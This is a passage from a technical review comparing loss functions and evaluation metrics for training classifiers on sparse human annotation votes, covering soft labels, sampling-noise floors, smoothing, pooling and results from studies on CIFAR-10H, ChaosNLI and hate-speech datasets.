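- Jensen–Shannon divergence: if the model gave probability u to the label that the rater chose, the loss is log 2 + ½[u log u − (1 + u) log(1 + u)], with slope ½ log(u/(1 + u)). Here u is q for an "unsafe" vote and 1 − q for a "safe" one. The two slopes balance when 0.3 log((1 + q)/q) = 0.7 log((2 − q)/(1 − q)), at q ≈ 0.18.

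With five votes per reply, the target share of "unsafe" votes can take six values. For Manhattan and Wasserstein distance, the best prediction is again the median target, which is 0.20 because there is a 17% chance of no "unsafe" votes and a 53% chance of at most one. For Jensen–Shannon divergence, balancing the slopes in the same way gives a best prediction of about 0.28.

| Loss | One vote | Five votes | Unlimited votes |
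|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss, Brier, ranked probability score | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.18 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| Manhattan, Wasserstein | 0 | 0.20 | 0.30 |

Reverse KL again needs a small positive number in place of each zero share, and with one vote per item the best prediction depends largely on that arbitrary number. The best q is 0.14 when the number is 0.01 and 0.06 when it is 0.001.

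The errors for Manhattan and Wasserstein distance are worst for small minorities. If 10% of people would object to each reply in a set, predicting that nobody would object scores best unless each reply has at least seven votes. With six votes, the chance that the sample contains no objectors is 53%.

Manhattan and Wasserstein distance fail differently on a five-point scale. If many replies have the harm item's distribution, (0.4, 0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.4), and one vote each, the expected Manhattan distance is lowest when the model puts all the probability on the most popular labels, 1 and 5, in any proportion. The expected Wasserstein distance is lowest when the probability is all on labels 2 to 4, because the median vote lies in that range. A confident prediction of 3, which no rater chose, has an expected Wasserstein loss of 1.80, compared with 1.96 for the true distribution.

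Bellemare, Danihelka and colleagues (2017), in *The Cramer Distance as a Solution to Biased Wasserstein Gradients*, proved that with two labels and one vote per item, training on Wasserstein distance drives the prediction to 0 or 1. With m votes, it drives the prediction to the median of the observed share, and the bias fades as m grows. They also proved that among losses that raise the gaps between cumulative shares to a power, only the squared version removes the bias. The squared version, which they call the Cramér distance, is the ranked probability score on a rating scale with equal steps.

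They then trained neural networks to predict the year of a song, from 1922 to 2011, with one true year per song. The network trained on the squared distance had a lower Wasserstein loss on test songs than all the others, including the one trained on Wasserstein distance itself. So even someone who intends to report Wasserstein distance may do better by training on the squared version, at least with one label per item.

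One vote per item can be enough for log loss when there is little to learn from each item. Tao, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth*, adjusted trained classifiers with a temperature, a single number that divides all the scores before the softmax. Higher temperatures make predictions less confident. Using a ResNet-50 image classifier and 5,000 CIFAR-10H images, they got a temperature of 2.03 from majority labels, 3.18 from the full vote distributions and 3.17 from one randomly drawn vote per image. But 5,000 votes are plenty for estimating one number, so the result does not show that one vote per image could teach a network which images people disagree about.

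These derivations also assume that the classifier has to treat similar items alike. A network large enough to memorize every training item can match each noisy soft label exactly, and then the choice of loss doesn't protect against the noise.

### Noise in the test scores

The same split applies when we use the votes to score a finished model. Suppose 30% of people would call each reply in a test set unsafe, and each reply has one vote. The table gives the expected scores of three models, one of which is exactly right.

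| Measure | Predicts 0.30 | Predicts 0.18 | Predicts 0 | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss | 0.61 | 0.65 | ∞ | 0.30 |
| Brier | 0.42 | 0.45 | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| Ranked probability score | 0.21 | 0.22 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Jensen–Shannon | 0.185 | 0.179 | 0.208 | 0.18 |
| Manhattan | 0.84 | 0.74 | 0.60 | 0 |
| Wasserstein | 0.42 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0 |

A larger test set only makes the wrong ranking more certain, but more votes per item help. With five votes, a model that predicts 0.20 still beats the correct one on Wasserstein distance, though only narrowly (0.167 against 0.173).

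In the 2025 competition on learning from disagreement, Ignatev and colleagues found that models optimized for smoother distributions generally scored poorly on the paraphrase dataset, where four annotators rate each pair on an 11-point scale. They suspected that Wasserstein distance unfairly penalizes smooth predictions when votes are sparse, and the median argument supports them. With four votes, if fewer than about 16% of raters would score at or below some point, the best prediction is that none would. The same holds at the top of the scale. Cutting off both tails therefore lowers the expected distance, even when the full prediction matches the annotator distribution exactly.

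For KL divergence, the Brier score and the ranked probability score, sampling noise adds the same expected amount to every model's score. That amount is the first term on the right of the Bregman equation. It is also the expected score of a perfect model, and therefore the minimum expected score for any model. For the Brier score, this minimum is exactly (1 − Σ pₖ²)/m. For the ranked probability score, it is Σ Pₙ(1 − Pₙ)/m, summed over the boundaries of the scale.

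The floor for KL divergence is approximately (K − 1)/(2m) nats for K labels and m votes per item. When the observed shares sₖ are close to pₖ, KL(s‖p) is roughly ½ Σ (sₖ − pₖ)²/pₖ. Each sₖ has variance pₖ(1 − pₖ)/m, so the average is ½ Σ (1 − pₖ)/m, which equals (K − 1)/(2m). For three labels, this is 0.2 with five votes and 0.01 with 100. The approximation is rough with five votes. The exact floor is then 0.245 for an item that splits people evenly three ways and 0.163 for one with shares of (0.9, 0.05, 0.05).

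A KL divergence of 0.25 on three-label items would therefore be close to perfect with five votes per item but clearly imperfect with 100. The best model that Nie and colleagues tested on ChaosNLI scored 0.46 against 100 votes per item, so sampling noise explains almost none of its error. Gneiting and Raftery warn that scores are directly comparable only when they cover the same set of situations. For vote distributions, the number of votes per item must also match, unless the researcher subtracts the floor.

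Researchers can estimate the Brier floor from the observed shares as (1 − Σ sₖ²)/(m − 1) and subtract it from the score. The estimate equals the floor on average and needs only two votes per item. For the harm item's ten votes, it is 0.66/9, or 0.07. For KL divergence, researchers can approximate the floor with the formula or compare the model with a second panel of raters. Jensen–Shannon, Manhattan and Wasserstein scores have no common floor to subtract, because the noise changes each model's score by a different amount.

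### Training on votes one at a time

Log loss has the same best prediction whether it uses single votes or vote shares, so a researcher can train a network on one vote at a time instead of on soft labels. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, tested whether this changes the result. They trained a small image classifier, ResNet-18, from scratch on 80% of the CIFAR-10H images and evaluated it against the full vote distributions for the other 20%.

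The baseline was ordinary soft cross-entropy. "Stochastic label sampling" randomly draws one label for each image at the start of every epoch (a pass through the training data), according to the image's vote shares. "Multipass" shuffles each image's votes once, then trains the network on one vote per epoch, returning to the first vote after the last. A control repeated multipass with a different shuffle.

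The gradient on the scores is q − p for a soft label. For a single vote it is q minus a vector with a 1 for the chosen label and 0 elsewhere. The single-vote gradient averages to q − p over votes, but it has extra variance of 1 − Σ pₖ², which is zero when raters agree and grows as they split.

To imitate sparse datasets, Gheibi and Ghazizadeh drew 5, 10, 25 or 50 votes per image from the full distribution of about 51 votes. The table gives the soft cross-entropy on the test images, averaged over five random seeds. About 0.15 of each figure is the entropy of the human votes, which no model can remove.

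| Training method | 5 votes | 10 votes | 25 votes | 50 votes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soft labels | 0.586 | 0.579 | 0.539 | 0.563 |
| Random sampling | 0.560 | 0.549 | 0.517 | 0.529 |
| Multipass | 0.565 | 0.537 | 0.512 | 0.524 |
| Multipass, second shuffle | 0.556 | 0.539 | 0.508 | 0.523 |

Single votes beat soft labels in all 12 comparisons, and in nine of them they did so with all five seeds. The improvement was larger for images whose sparse soft label was further from the full distribution, though the correlation was weak (0.05 to 0.16). The extra variance probably makes it harder for the network to memorize a misleading soft label, but the experiment does not isolate the cause. Networks trained on single votes also ended in flatter regions of the loss surface, where small changes to the weights affect the loss less. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh do not claim that this explains the improvement.

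With the full distributions, the advantage disappeared. Over ten seeds, soft cross-entropy was 0.505 for random sampling and 0.510 for soft labels, a difference well within the variation between seeds. Both had 87% accuracy and an entropy correlation (how well the model's uncertainty tracks human disagreement across images) of 0.39. Training on majority labels gave a soft cross-entropy of 0.728 and an entropy correlation of 0.29.

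Another control sampled each image's labels from a different image's vote distribution. The overall amount of disagreement was unchanged, but accuracy fell to 12%, barely above chance for ten labels, and soft cross-entropy rose to 2.30, about the same as giving every label equal probability. Randomly sampled labels therefore do not help merely by making the network less confident.

The sampled labels also had to keep changing. Soft cross-entropy rose from 0.503 to 0.546 when the network kept the same label for five epochs, and to 0.669 when it kept the same label for 50. Drawing one vote per image and reusing it throughout training is therefore a poor substitute for repeatedly drawing new ones.

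Five seeds are too few to settle the sparse-vote result. Even when all five show a difference in the same direction, the smallest p-value the paired test can produce is 1/32, or 0.031. After correction for 12 comparisons, the smallest p-value would have to be below about 0.004, so no single comparison could reach significance. Soft labels also did worse with 50 votes than with 25, which suggests that chance differences between runs are as large as some of the gains. The sparse votes were simulated, and the study covers one dataset and one type of network. Still, the method takes very little effort to try when a project has kept its raw votes.

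Manhattan and Wasserstein distance are the wrong losses for training on one vote per step. Manhattan distance would lead the model to predict the majority label, and Wasserstein distance the median score, even if the votes came from a panel of thousands.

### Smoothing

A common remedy for sparse votes is to add α imaginary votes to every label before computing the shares. A label with cₖ real votes then gets a share of (cₖ + α)/(m + Kα). For the harm item, α = 0.2 raises the share of 3s from 0 to 0.02 and lowers the share of 5s from 0.40 to 0.38. With α = 1, the two shares become 0.07 and 0.33.

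Kohli tried this on ChaosNLI, drawing small samples from its 100 votes per item and training the language model DeBERTa with KL divergence as the loss. With ten votes per item and α = 1/3, KL divergence on test items fell from 0.150 to 0.137, close to the 0.136 from all 100 votes. Entropy correlation rose from 0.594 to 0.617, short of the 0.640 from all 100 votes, and the rise was not statistically significant. With three votes per item, α = 1/3 barely changed KL divergence, and α = 1 worsened it from 0.160 to 0.209. Kohli used five samples of votes but only one model seed.

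Smoothing biases the target, because its average is no longer p. If 30% of people would say "unsafe" and each reply has one vote, adding half a vote to each label moves the prediction that minimizes expected log loss from 0.30 to 0.40. With five votes, it moves to 0.33. Smoothing helps only if it reduces the error from noise by more than the error this bias adds, and the best α has to be found by testing against items with many votes.

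Label smoothing needs only the majority label. It takes a fixed share of the probability from that label and spreads it evenly over all the labels. In Kohli's experiments, the best of five strengths reduced KL divergence from 0.226 to 0.175. Entropy correlation stayed between 0.45 and 0.49 across the five strengths, no better than with majority labels alone, while three real votes per item gave 0.57. The strongest setting beat 100 real votes on the most contested third of the items (0.143 against 0.167) but did far worse on the clearest third (0.265 against 0.121). Label smoothing makes every target equally uncertain, so the model gets no information about which items people dispute.

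### Pooling similar items

Votes can also be pooled across items. If ten similar replies have five votes each, their combined soft label rests on 50 votes, and with three possible labels the noise in KL divergence falls from about 0.2 to 0.02. But similar replies may not share a distribution. Pooling the three replies from the previous section, which 10%, 10% and 70% of people would call unsafe, assigns 30% to each and hides the fact that most people object to the third.

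As a rough rule under the Brier score, pooling votes across a large group of items reduces the average error only if the true shares within the group vary by less than the sampling error of a single item's share. When the true share is 0.3, that error has a standard deviation of about 0.2 with five votes and about 0.06 with 50. Even when pooling reduces the average error, estimates become less accurate for the items that differ most from their group, and on safety data those may be the ones that matter.

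Ignatev and colleagues tried a form of pooling on the paraphrase dataset, which has four votes per item. They grouped sentence pairs with similar soft labels into clusters, then trained a model to predict both each pair's cluster and its soft label. The best version had a Wasserstein distance of 1.66, compared with 1.59 for a model trained directly on cumulative distances without clusters.

This was a weak test of pooling, because the model still trained on each pair's own four votes and the dataset has only 400 training pairs. Clustering by observed votes also leaves sampling error in place, because two pairs with quite different annotator distributions can receive the same four votes by chance and end up in the same cluster. Clustering by text avoids this, but pairs with similar wording may not produce similar disagreement. For example, a reclaimed slur and a hostile one can appear in almost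 the same sentence.

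## Experiments that compare training losses on unordered labels

When votes are few, soft cross-entropy has an advantage in theory. The prediction that minimises its expected value is the average of the true shares, while Jensen–Shannon divergence and Manhattan distance pull predictions towards the majority. Most training experiments do not test this, because they use cross-entropy throughout and change the target from a single label to the soft label. They show whether training on vote shares helps, but not which divergence to use. Only a few studies keep the target fixed and change the loss.

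### Soft labels against single labels

Peterson and colleagues trained eight kinds of image network twice, once on the vote shares in CIFAR-10H and once on the standard single labels for the same images. These images are CIFAR-10's test set, so the researchers tested the networks on CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images and on progressively less similar images from other collections. Training on vote shares rather than single labels raised accuracy from 83.5% to 84.5% on the CIFAR-10 images and from 49.4% to 51.4% on the least similar ones, where an ibex counts as a deer and a zebra as a horse.

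Cross-entropy against the standard labels improved much more, from about 0.7 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the least similar pictures. The networks trained on single labels did worse on this penalty with new images, even though they had been trained to minimize it. They were far more confident in their wrong answers than the soft-label networks were, and only slightly more confident in their right ones.

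CIFAR-10H has many votes per image, mostly from careful people. *A Case for Soft Loss Functions* (Uma, Fornaciari and colleagues, 2020) also repeats the comparison on two noisier datasets. In one, annotators marked the part of speech of words in tweets. In the other, LabelMe, they sorted photographs into kinds of scene, such as street or forest. Annotators were right a little under 70% of the time on both, compared with 95% on CIFAR-10H. The table compares training on majority labels with training on soft labels, with accuracy measured against reference ("gold") labels.

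| Dataset | Votes per item | Accuracy | Soft cross-entropy | Entropy correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parts of speech | 5 | 77.9% → 80.0% | 2.58 → 1.67 | 0.52 → 0.67 |
| LabelMe | 2.5 | 80.4% → 84.9% | 3.07 → 1.64 | 0.15 → 0.39 |
| CIFAR-10H | 51 | 65.7% → 66.6% | 2.63 → 1.11 | 0.13 → 0.22 |

The accuracy gain on CIFAR-10H is about as large as the variation between runs. The other gains are clearer, although the soft-label models had an advantage on soft cross-entropy because they trained on it.

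Accuracy was a poor guide to how well a model matched the votes. Training on the gold labels gave 97.2% accuracy on LabelMe, but the worst soft cross-entropy of any method (4.86) and an entropy correlation of about zero. On CIFAR-10H, a method that estimates each annotator's biases had the best accuracy, 68.3%, and the worst soft cross-entropy, 3.51.

For the two noisier datasets, Uma and colleagues did not use plain vote shares. They applied the softmax function to the vote counts, which gives every label some probability even if nobody chose it. The size of this effect depends heavily on the number of votes. With 17 possible parts of speech and a 3–2 split, the softmax gives 0.47 and 0.17 to the two labels with votes and spreads the remaining 0.35 over the 15 labels without any. With many votes it does the opposite. One CIFAR-10H image drew 33 votes for dog, 13 for deer and 4 for horse,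 and the softmax of those counts gives dog practically all the probability, so the soft label becomes a majority label. (The gold label for that image is deer.)

The softmax therefore acts as strong smoothing on small samples and as majority voting on large ones, and the accuracies fit this. It gave higher accuracy than plain shares on parts of speech (80.0% against 79.0%) and LabelMe (84.9% against 83.5%), but lower accuracy on CIFAR-10H (65.5% against 66.6%). Plain shares still gave higher accuracy than majority labels on all three datasets, so smoothing accounts for only part of the improvement.

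Singh and colleagues ran a more recent comparison on ChaosNLI, on their selection of CIFAR-10H images, and on POPQUORN, a collection of texts rated for politeness. They kept large pretrained models fixed and trained only a small classifier on top, with ten random seeds for each target.

| Dataset | Votes per item | KL, majority labels | KL, soft labels | Reduction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
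| CIFAR-10H subset | 50 | 0.596 | 0.406 | 32% | 78.5% → 78.1% |
| ChaosNLI | 100 | 0.367 | 0.319 | 13% | 51.8% → 55.3% |
| POPQUORN | 6.7 | 0.430 | 0.361 | 16% | 52.0% → 52.0% |

KL divergence fell by about 20% on average across the three datasets. Singh and colleagues give the average as 32%, which is the figure for the image dataset alone. The reduction was statistically significant on every dataset, and accuracy changed significantly only on ChaosNLI, where it rose.

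The percentages are also hard to compare because sampling noise sets a different minimum for each dataset. The estimate (K − 1)/(2m) gives a minimum of 0.01 for ChaosNLI but about 0.30 for POPQUORN, which has five labels and 6.7 votes per item. The true minimum is lower where raters rarely choose some of the labels, but noise could still make up much of the 0.361. If so, soft labels removed considerably more than 16% of the error that a better model could avoid.

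The choice of model can matter more than the choice of target. Kohli trained the whole DeBERTa network on majority labels alone and got a KL divergence of 0.226 on ChaosNLI. Singh and colleagues trained with soft labels but kept their network fixed, and their divergence was much higher, at 0.319. The comparison is rough because the two studies did not use the same test items.

Part of any reduction in KL may come from lower overall confidence, which label smoothing can produce without extra votes. Singh and colleagues did not include a label-smoothing control. Their entropy correlations are better evidence, because label smoothing did not improve entropy correlation in Kohli's experiments. On ChaosNLI the correlation rose from 0.13 to 0.28.

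Several teams have measured the same correlation on CIFAR-10H. In *Uncertainty Estimation by Human Perception versus Neural Models*, Mendes, Romano and Garlan (2025) found that adding soft labels improved on ordinary cross-entropy, while five alternative training and calibration methods, including ensembles, barely did.

| Study | Model | Single labels | Soft labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uma and colleagues | ResNet-34 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
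| Mendes and colleagues | ResNet-18 | 0.22 | 0.34 |
| Gheibi and Ghazizadeh | ResNet-18 | 0.29 | 0.39 |
| Singh and colleagues (selected images) | fixed DINOv2 with a small classifier | 0.35 | 0.49 |

Mendes and colleagues also tested two image datasets with about four to six votes per image. The correlation with human entropy rose from 0.34 to 0.47 on one and from zero to 0.09 on the other. With so few votes, human entropy is a noisy estimate, so even a perfect model would have a correlation below 1. Across the datasets, the gain is between 0.09 and 0.14, although the starting points vary a lot. Even the highest correlation leaves most of the variation in human disagreement unexplained.

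### Separating corrected labels from soft labels

Collecting more votes can improve a model in two ways. The new votes may replace a wrong majority label with a better one, or the share of votes for each label may provide information that no single label could. Comparing new soft labels with old single labels does not separate the two effects.

In *An Assessment of Human vs. Model Uncertainty in Soft-Label Learning and Calibration*, Pavlovic, Paun and Poesio (2026) separated them by adding a third target, the majority label from the new votes. They recruited 480 people to relabel images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and Ambiguous-MNIST, whose images come from a generative model that blends two digits. Each image received about six annotations. Annotators answered "yes", "no" or "unsure" for every digit from 0 to 9, and could answer "yes" to more than one. The soft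 labels average these answers, so they combine disagreement between people with each person's own doubts.

The table gives the KL divergence for LeNet, the most capable of the three small networks in the study, averaged over six seeds.

| Training target | MNIST, disputed images | Ambiguous-MNIST, disputed images | Ambiguous-MNIST, unanimous images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original labels | 2.21 | 1.61 | 0.53 |
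| New majority labels | 1.66 | 0.91 | 0.27 |
| New soft labels | 0.67 | 0.48 | 0.26 |

On the disputed MNIST images, about a third of the improvement came from the new majority labels and two thirds from the vote shares. On the disputed ambiguous images, the proportions were roughly reversed because people disagreed with the original label on a third of that dataset. On unanimous images, soft labels gave LeNet almost no further reduction in KL. This is expected if the vote shares help by carrying information about disagreement, and it means an average over a dataset of mostly easy images will understate their effect on disputed ones.

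The two effects are also easy to confuse in the accuracy results. On the unanimous ambiguous images, LeNet gained 14.8 percentage points from correcting the labels and only 4.0 from making them soft. Without the middle row, a reader would have attributed all 18.8 points to soft labels.

The original labels for Ambiguous-MNIST are distributions produced by an existing digit classifier. A LeNet trained on them matched the classifier's labels on 88% of the disputed images, but matched the new human majority labels on 56%. For a slightly simpler network, Pavlovic and colleagues also measured the rank correlation between the model's confidence and the share of annotators who were unsure. It was −0.72 after training on human soft labels, −0.38 with human majority labels and −0.10 with the classifier's distributions. Soft labels are thus not much use for making confidence reflect human uncertainty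 if they reproduce another model's uncertainty. The result concerns one way of generating labels for very simple images, and Pavlovic and colleagues caution against extending it to language or natural photographs.

### Changing the loss and keeping the target

In *Beyond Black & White*, Fornaciari, Plank and colleagues (2021) compared KL divergence, reverse KL and soft cross-entropy as losses for training on soft labels. They gave a network two outputs, one for the ordinary single label and one for the soft label, and added the two losses together. Predicting the single label was the main task, and predicting the soft label was an auxiliary task meant to prevent overfitting. They tested the losses on part-of-speech tagging and on stemming, in which the network decides whether a proposed stem belongs to a word.

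The fairest version of the experiment trained both outputs on the same votes. The figures are accuracy against gold labels, averaged over ten runs.

| Loss on the soft-label output | Tagging, cross-validation | Tagging, separate test set | Stemming |
|---|---|---|---|
| No such output | 75.2% | 77.8% | 71.3% |
| KL | 75.8% | 78.6% | 73.2% |
| Soft cross-entropy | 76.0% | 78.5% | 74.4% |
| Reverse KL | 76.0% | 79.2% | 77.5% |

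KL and soft cross-entropy differ only by a constant, so any gap between those two rows should be due to chance. The largest such gap is 1.2 percentage points, on stemming. Reverse KL leads by 3.1 points on stemming, which may reflect a real difference, but by much less on tagging. Fornaciari and colleagues report no significant difference between the losses. On stemming, the F1 score, which weighs the classes differently from accuracy, fell slightly with all three losses.

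They did not measure how well the auxiliary output matched the votes, so the experiment does not show which direction of KL predicts disagreement better. Reverse KL tends to give less probability to rare labels when a network cannot fit every item. That may well help a network that mainly has to predict one label, but hurt one that has to estimate the share of votes for rare labels.

A more recent study includes squared error, the loss used in the Brier score. Naryzhnyi, Popkov and Bakalin (2026), in *Evaluation protocols for historical script classification*, trained a ResNet-50 to recognise 14 types of medieval Hebrew script. Their soft labels come from an expert's scores for how closely each manuscript resembles different styles. Because the labels don't come from votes, they don't have the sampling noise of a small panel. All test manuscripts were new to the network. The table gives results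 for whole pages, with Jensen–Shannon divergence measured from the expert's distribution.

| Training | Accuracy | Jensen–Shannon | Expected calibration error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single labels | 54.1% | 0.290 | 0.163 |
| Soft cross-entropy | 50.9% | 0.253 | 0.094 |
| KL | 52.2% | 0.251 | 0.082 |
| Squared error | 51.9% | 0.256 | 0.052 |
| Label smoothing | 52.0% | 0.300 | 0.092 |

The predictions in the three soft-label rows are almost equally far from the expert's distribution. Squared error had a lower calibration error, including in repeat runs. But calibration error is calculated by comparing the top answer with the single label, which is a doubtful test on pages where the expert saw a mixture of styles. Label smoothing reduced the calibration error about as much as soft cross-entropy did, but it did not bring predictions any closer to the expert's distribution.

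Naryzhnyi and colleagues confirmed that KL and soft cross-entropy are the same procedure by showing that the two produced identical predictions with the same seed and hardware. The rows in the table come from earlier runs on a machine that did not reproduce results exactly. When the researchers scored whole manuscripts, accuracy differed between those two runs by 4.7 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.2 to 8.8), which would be significant in an ordinary test. Such an interval accounts for the choice of test manuscripts but not for the variation from retraining the network. Comparing two losses with one run each could therefore easily suggest that one is better when they are equivalent.

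On the 97 pages where the expert did not clearly favour one class, training on soft labels cut the divergence from 0.386 to about 0.27, but accuracy against the single label fell from 44% to between 24% and 28%. The drop in accuracy was not statistically significant, because those pages come from only 16 manuscripts, but it is large enough that anyone who also needs a single label from the model should check for it.

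Naryzhnyi and colleagues acknowledge that scoring by a divergence favors the soft-label models, which were trained to match the same kind of target. The test on new manuscripts and the failure of label smoothing make their result more convincing than a lower loss alone would. The same concern applies to Singh and colleagues, who trained with soft cross-entropy and scored by KL divergence.

### Fourteen methods on six datasets

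Kurniawan and colleagues avoided much of this problem by scoring every method on six metrics and training some models directly on the metrics. Their study is the broadest comparison so far, with 14 training methods and these six datasets:

| Dataset | Task | Items | Votes per item | Labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HS-Brexit | hate speech | 1,000 | 6 | 2 |
| MD-Agreement | offensive language | 10,000 | 5 | 2 |
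| ArMIS | misogyny, in Arabic | 1,000 | 3 | 2 |
| ChaosNLI | natural language inference | 3,000 | 100 | 3 |
| MFRC | moral sentiment | 18,000 | 3.4 | 8, several allowed |
| TAG | area of law | 11,000 | 5.5 | 33, several allowed |

The baseline was majority voting. Soft labelling used vote shares as training targets, with soft cross-entropy as the loss. Repeated labelling made each vote a separate training example, so an item with 100 votes appeared 100 times. A variant included each chosen label once per item, however many votes it had. Another method predicted the soft label and the majority label together. Two methods gave more weight to items whose annotators usually agree with the majority, and two more modelled each annotator and combined the predictions.

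The remaining five methods were new. Three used a metric as the loss: Jensen–Shannon divergence, soft micro F1 and soft macro F1. With one label per item, soft micro F1 equals soft accuracy, so training on it amounts to training on Manhattan distance. The last two methods computed the cross-entropy for every vote on an item, and one trained only on the smallest value while the other trained only on the largest.

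Kurniawan and colleagues ran each applicable method three times on a language model of about 100 million parameters (RoBERTa, or TwHIN-BERT for tweets) and on LLaMA 3 with 8 billion. They did not use LLaMA 3 on Arabic data, and they counted the two halves of ChaosNLI separately, which gives 13 pairs of dataset and model. Evaluating each pair on six metrics gives 78 settings. Soft labels and repeated labels each beat majority voting in 68 of them.

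| Metrics | Settings | Soft labels better | Repeated labels better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score only the most popular labels (accuracy or micro F1, macro F1) | 26 | 18 | 19 |
| Score the distribution (the other four) | 52 | 50 | 49 |

Most of majority voting's wins are on metrics that ignore the label distribution, where it should be strongest. Eight of its ten wins over soft labels also involve LLaMA. Five of its ten wins over repeated labels are on ArMIS, which is the smallest dataset and has the fewest votes, and where the results of all methods varied more between runs.

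The 78 settings consist of six scores for each of 13 pairs of dataset and model. The six scores are far from independent. On simulated data, for example, the Jensen–Shannon metric and soft accuracy had a correlation above 0.9. A more realistic sample size is therefore 13, which is still large for this literature.

Soft labels and repeated labels matched or beat training directly on the evaluation metric (Jensen–Shannon divergence, soft accuracy or soft micro F1) in 23 of 26 settings. Bellemare and colleagues' experiment with song dates had a similar outcome.

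With three to six votes per item, Jensen–Shannon divergence and soft accuracy both reward predictions that understate minority shares, which should favour models trained on these measures. Models trained with cross-entropy still scored as well. The other losses may have trained less effectively because their gradients are weak on badly wrong predictions. For LLaMA, Kurniawan and colleagues also used one default learning rate for every loss instead of tuning it, which could have disadvantaged the losses with smaller gradients.

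All three exceptions are on MFRC, which has 3.4 votes per item. The matching losses may do better there because training and testing share a bias towards small shares. But this explanation is uncertain, because ArMIS has even fewer votes per item and no exceptions.

Training on soft micro F1 sometimes failed completely. On HS-Brexit, TwHIN-BERT gave one label a probability of zero for every test tweet. Kurniawan and colleagues attribute this to the imbalance between common and rare labels. The theory of Manhattan distance predicts a similar failure, because the best single prediction for all tweets is the median share, which is zero if most tweets received no votes for hate speech. Soft macro F1, which gives each label equal importance, did not fail this way. It and Jensen–Shannon divergence generally did well, though not as well as soft or repeated labels.

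Training on the smallest of the annotators' losses also did badly, consistently scoring below majority voting on ArMIS and ChaosNLI. This loss lets the model fit only the annotator whose label is already closest to its prediction.

Soft and repeated labels have the same best prediction, and they usually performed about equally. Repeated labels did better with LLaMA on HS-Brexit and ChaosNLI. Training on soft labels for as many steps did not close the gap, so longer training does not explain it. Kurniawan and colleagues suggest that a large model benefits from seeing one vote at a time. Gheibi and Ghazizadeh also found an advantage for single votes, but with sparse votes and a small network, whereas ChaosNLI has 100 votes per item. Repeated labels also made the ChaosNLI training data 100 times larger, which adds considerable computation for a large model. Drawing one random vote per item in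 each epoch would avoid this increase.

According to Kurniawan and colleagues, Uma and others had already found in 2021 that soft labels did well, and that repeated labels did well on simple classification. Lawyers who compared the models' predictions for the legal dataset ranked soft labels first among 13 methods for LLaMA but only fifth for RoBERTa. For LLaMA, they also ranked majority voting above repeated labels.

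Kurniawan and colleagues left out KL divergence as a metric because they expected it to correlate highly with metrics they already had. They also did not report the Brier score, and they included no squared-error loss or reverse KL. Their results support soft cross-entropy over Jensen–Shannon and Manhattan losses, but do not help to choose between soft cross-entropy and the Brier score, the two with the strongest theoretical support for unordered labels.

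### Losses built to resist wrong labels

Some losses are meant to ignore rare votes. Mean absolute error, which is Manhattan distance up to a constant factor, resists wrong labels but is hard to train with. In *Generalized Jensen-Shannon Divergence Loss for Learning with Noisy Labels*, Englesson and Azizpour (2021) therefore use a weighted Jensen–Shannon divergence to interpolate between mean absolute error and cross-entropy.

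Let s be the target, q the prediction and π a weight between 0 and 1. The comparison point is r = πs + (1 − π)q, and the loss is

π KL(s‖r) + (1 − π) KL(q‖r).

At π = ½, this loss is the ordinary Jensen–Shannon divergence. Dividing the loss by −(1 − π) log(1 − π) keeps its scale steady as π changes. If the target is a single vote and the model gave that label probability u, the scaled loss approaches −log u, which is cross-entropy, as π goes to 0. As π goes to 1, it approaches 1 − u, which is half the Manhattan distance between the target and the prediction.

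Manhattan distance is robust to random errors because votes scattered evenly over the labels don't change the best prediction. The loss on a vote for label k is 2(1 − qₖ), where qₖ is the probability the model gives that label. The sum over all K labels is 2(K − 1) whatever the model predicts, so evenly scattered votes only add a constant to the average loss. If every item has one right answer and most votes are correct, the best prediction is still that answer.

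Genuine minority votes get the same treatment. In the earlier example of indistinguishable replies that 30% of people would call unsafe, with one vote each, the best prediction depends on π:

| Weight π | Best prediction of "unsafe" |
|---|---|
| close to 0 (cross-entropy) | 0.30 |
| 0.1 | 0.28 |
| 0.5 (Jensen–Shannon) | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0.04 |
| close to 1 (Manhattan) | 0 |

Englesson and Azizpour also extend the loss to more than two distributions, so that it penalizes a network for inconsistent predictions around a training example. They had noticed that networks trained with cross-entropy predict less consistently around wrongly labelled examples. Penalizing inconsistency is sensible for photographs, since a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. It is riskier for toxic language, where changing one word can change the correct label.

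They report state-of-the-art results on CIFAR images with artificial label errors and on WebVision, an image collection with real label errors. In these benchmarks, every departure from the correct label counts as an error, so the results do not show that the loss suits contested judgments.

Whether the resistance is a fault depends on how many of the rare votes are errors. The next table gives the best prediction of "unsafe" under each loss, assuming that each reply has one vote and that some raters choose "safe" or "unsafe" at random.

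| Random votes | True share "unsafe" | Soft cross-entropy | Jensen–Shannon |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.18 |
| 10% | 0.30 | 0.32 | 0.21 |
| 25% | 0.30 | 0.35 | 0.26 |
| 10% | 0 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| 25% | 0 | 0.13 | 0.01 |

Jensen–Shannon divergence is clearly better on replies that nobody really considers unsafe. On contested replies, it does more harm than the random votes do when they make up 10% of all votes, and about as much when they make up 25%. This makes it a poor choice for a safety classifier that has to report how many people object, unless the data are very noisy.

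A better remedy is to estimate the errors and correct for them. A project could include some items with obvious answers to measure how often raters choose at random. If a quarter of the votes are random, half of those will be "unsafe", so an observed share of 0.35 corresponds to a true share of (0.35 − 0.125)/0.75, or 0.30. Errors that lean towards one label need a different correction, and a rater who misreads the scale will not look random.

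## Experiments on ordered ratings

People often rate harm, sarcasm and quality on scales, but soft cross-entropy ignores the order of the scores. Computer vision researchers have trained networks with losses that account for order since 2015, mostly to predict ratings of photographs. Experiments on text are fewer and harder to interpret.

### From moving votes to comparing cumulative shares

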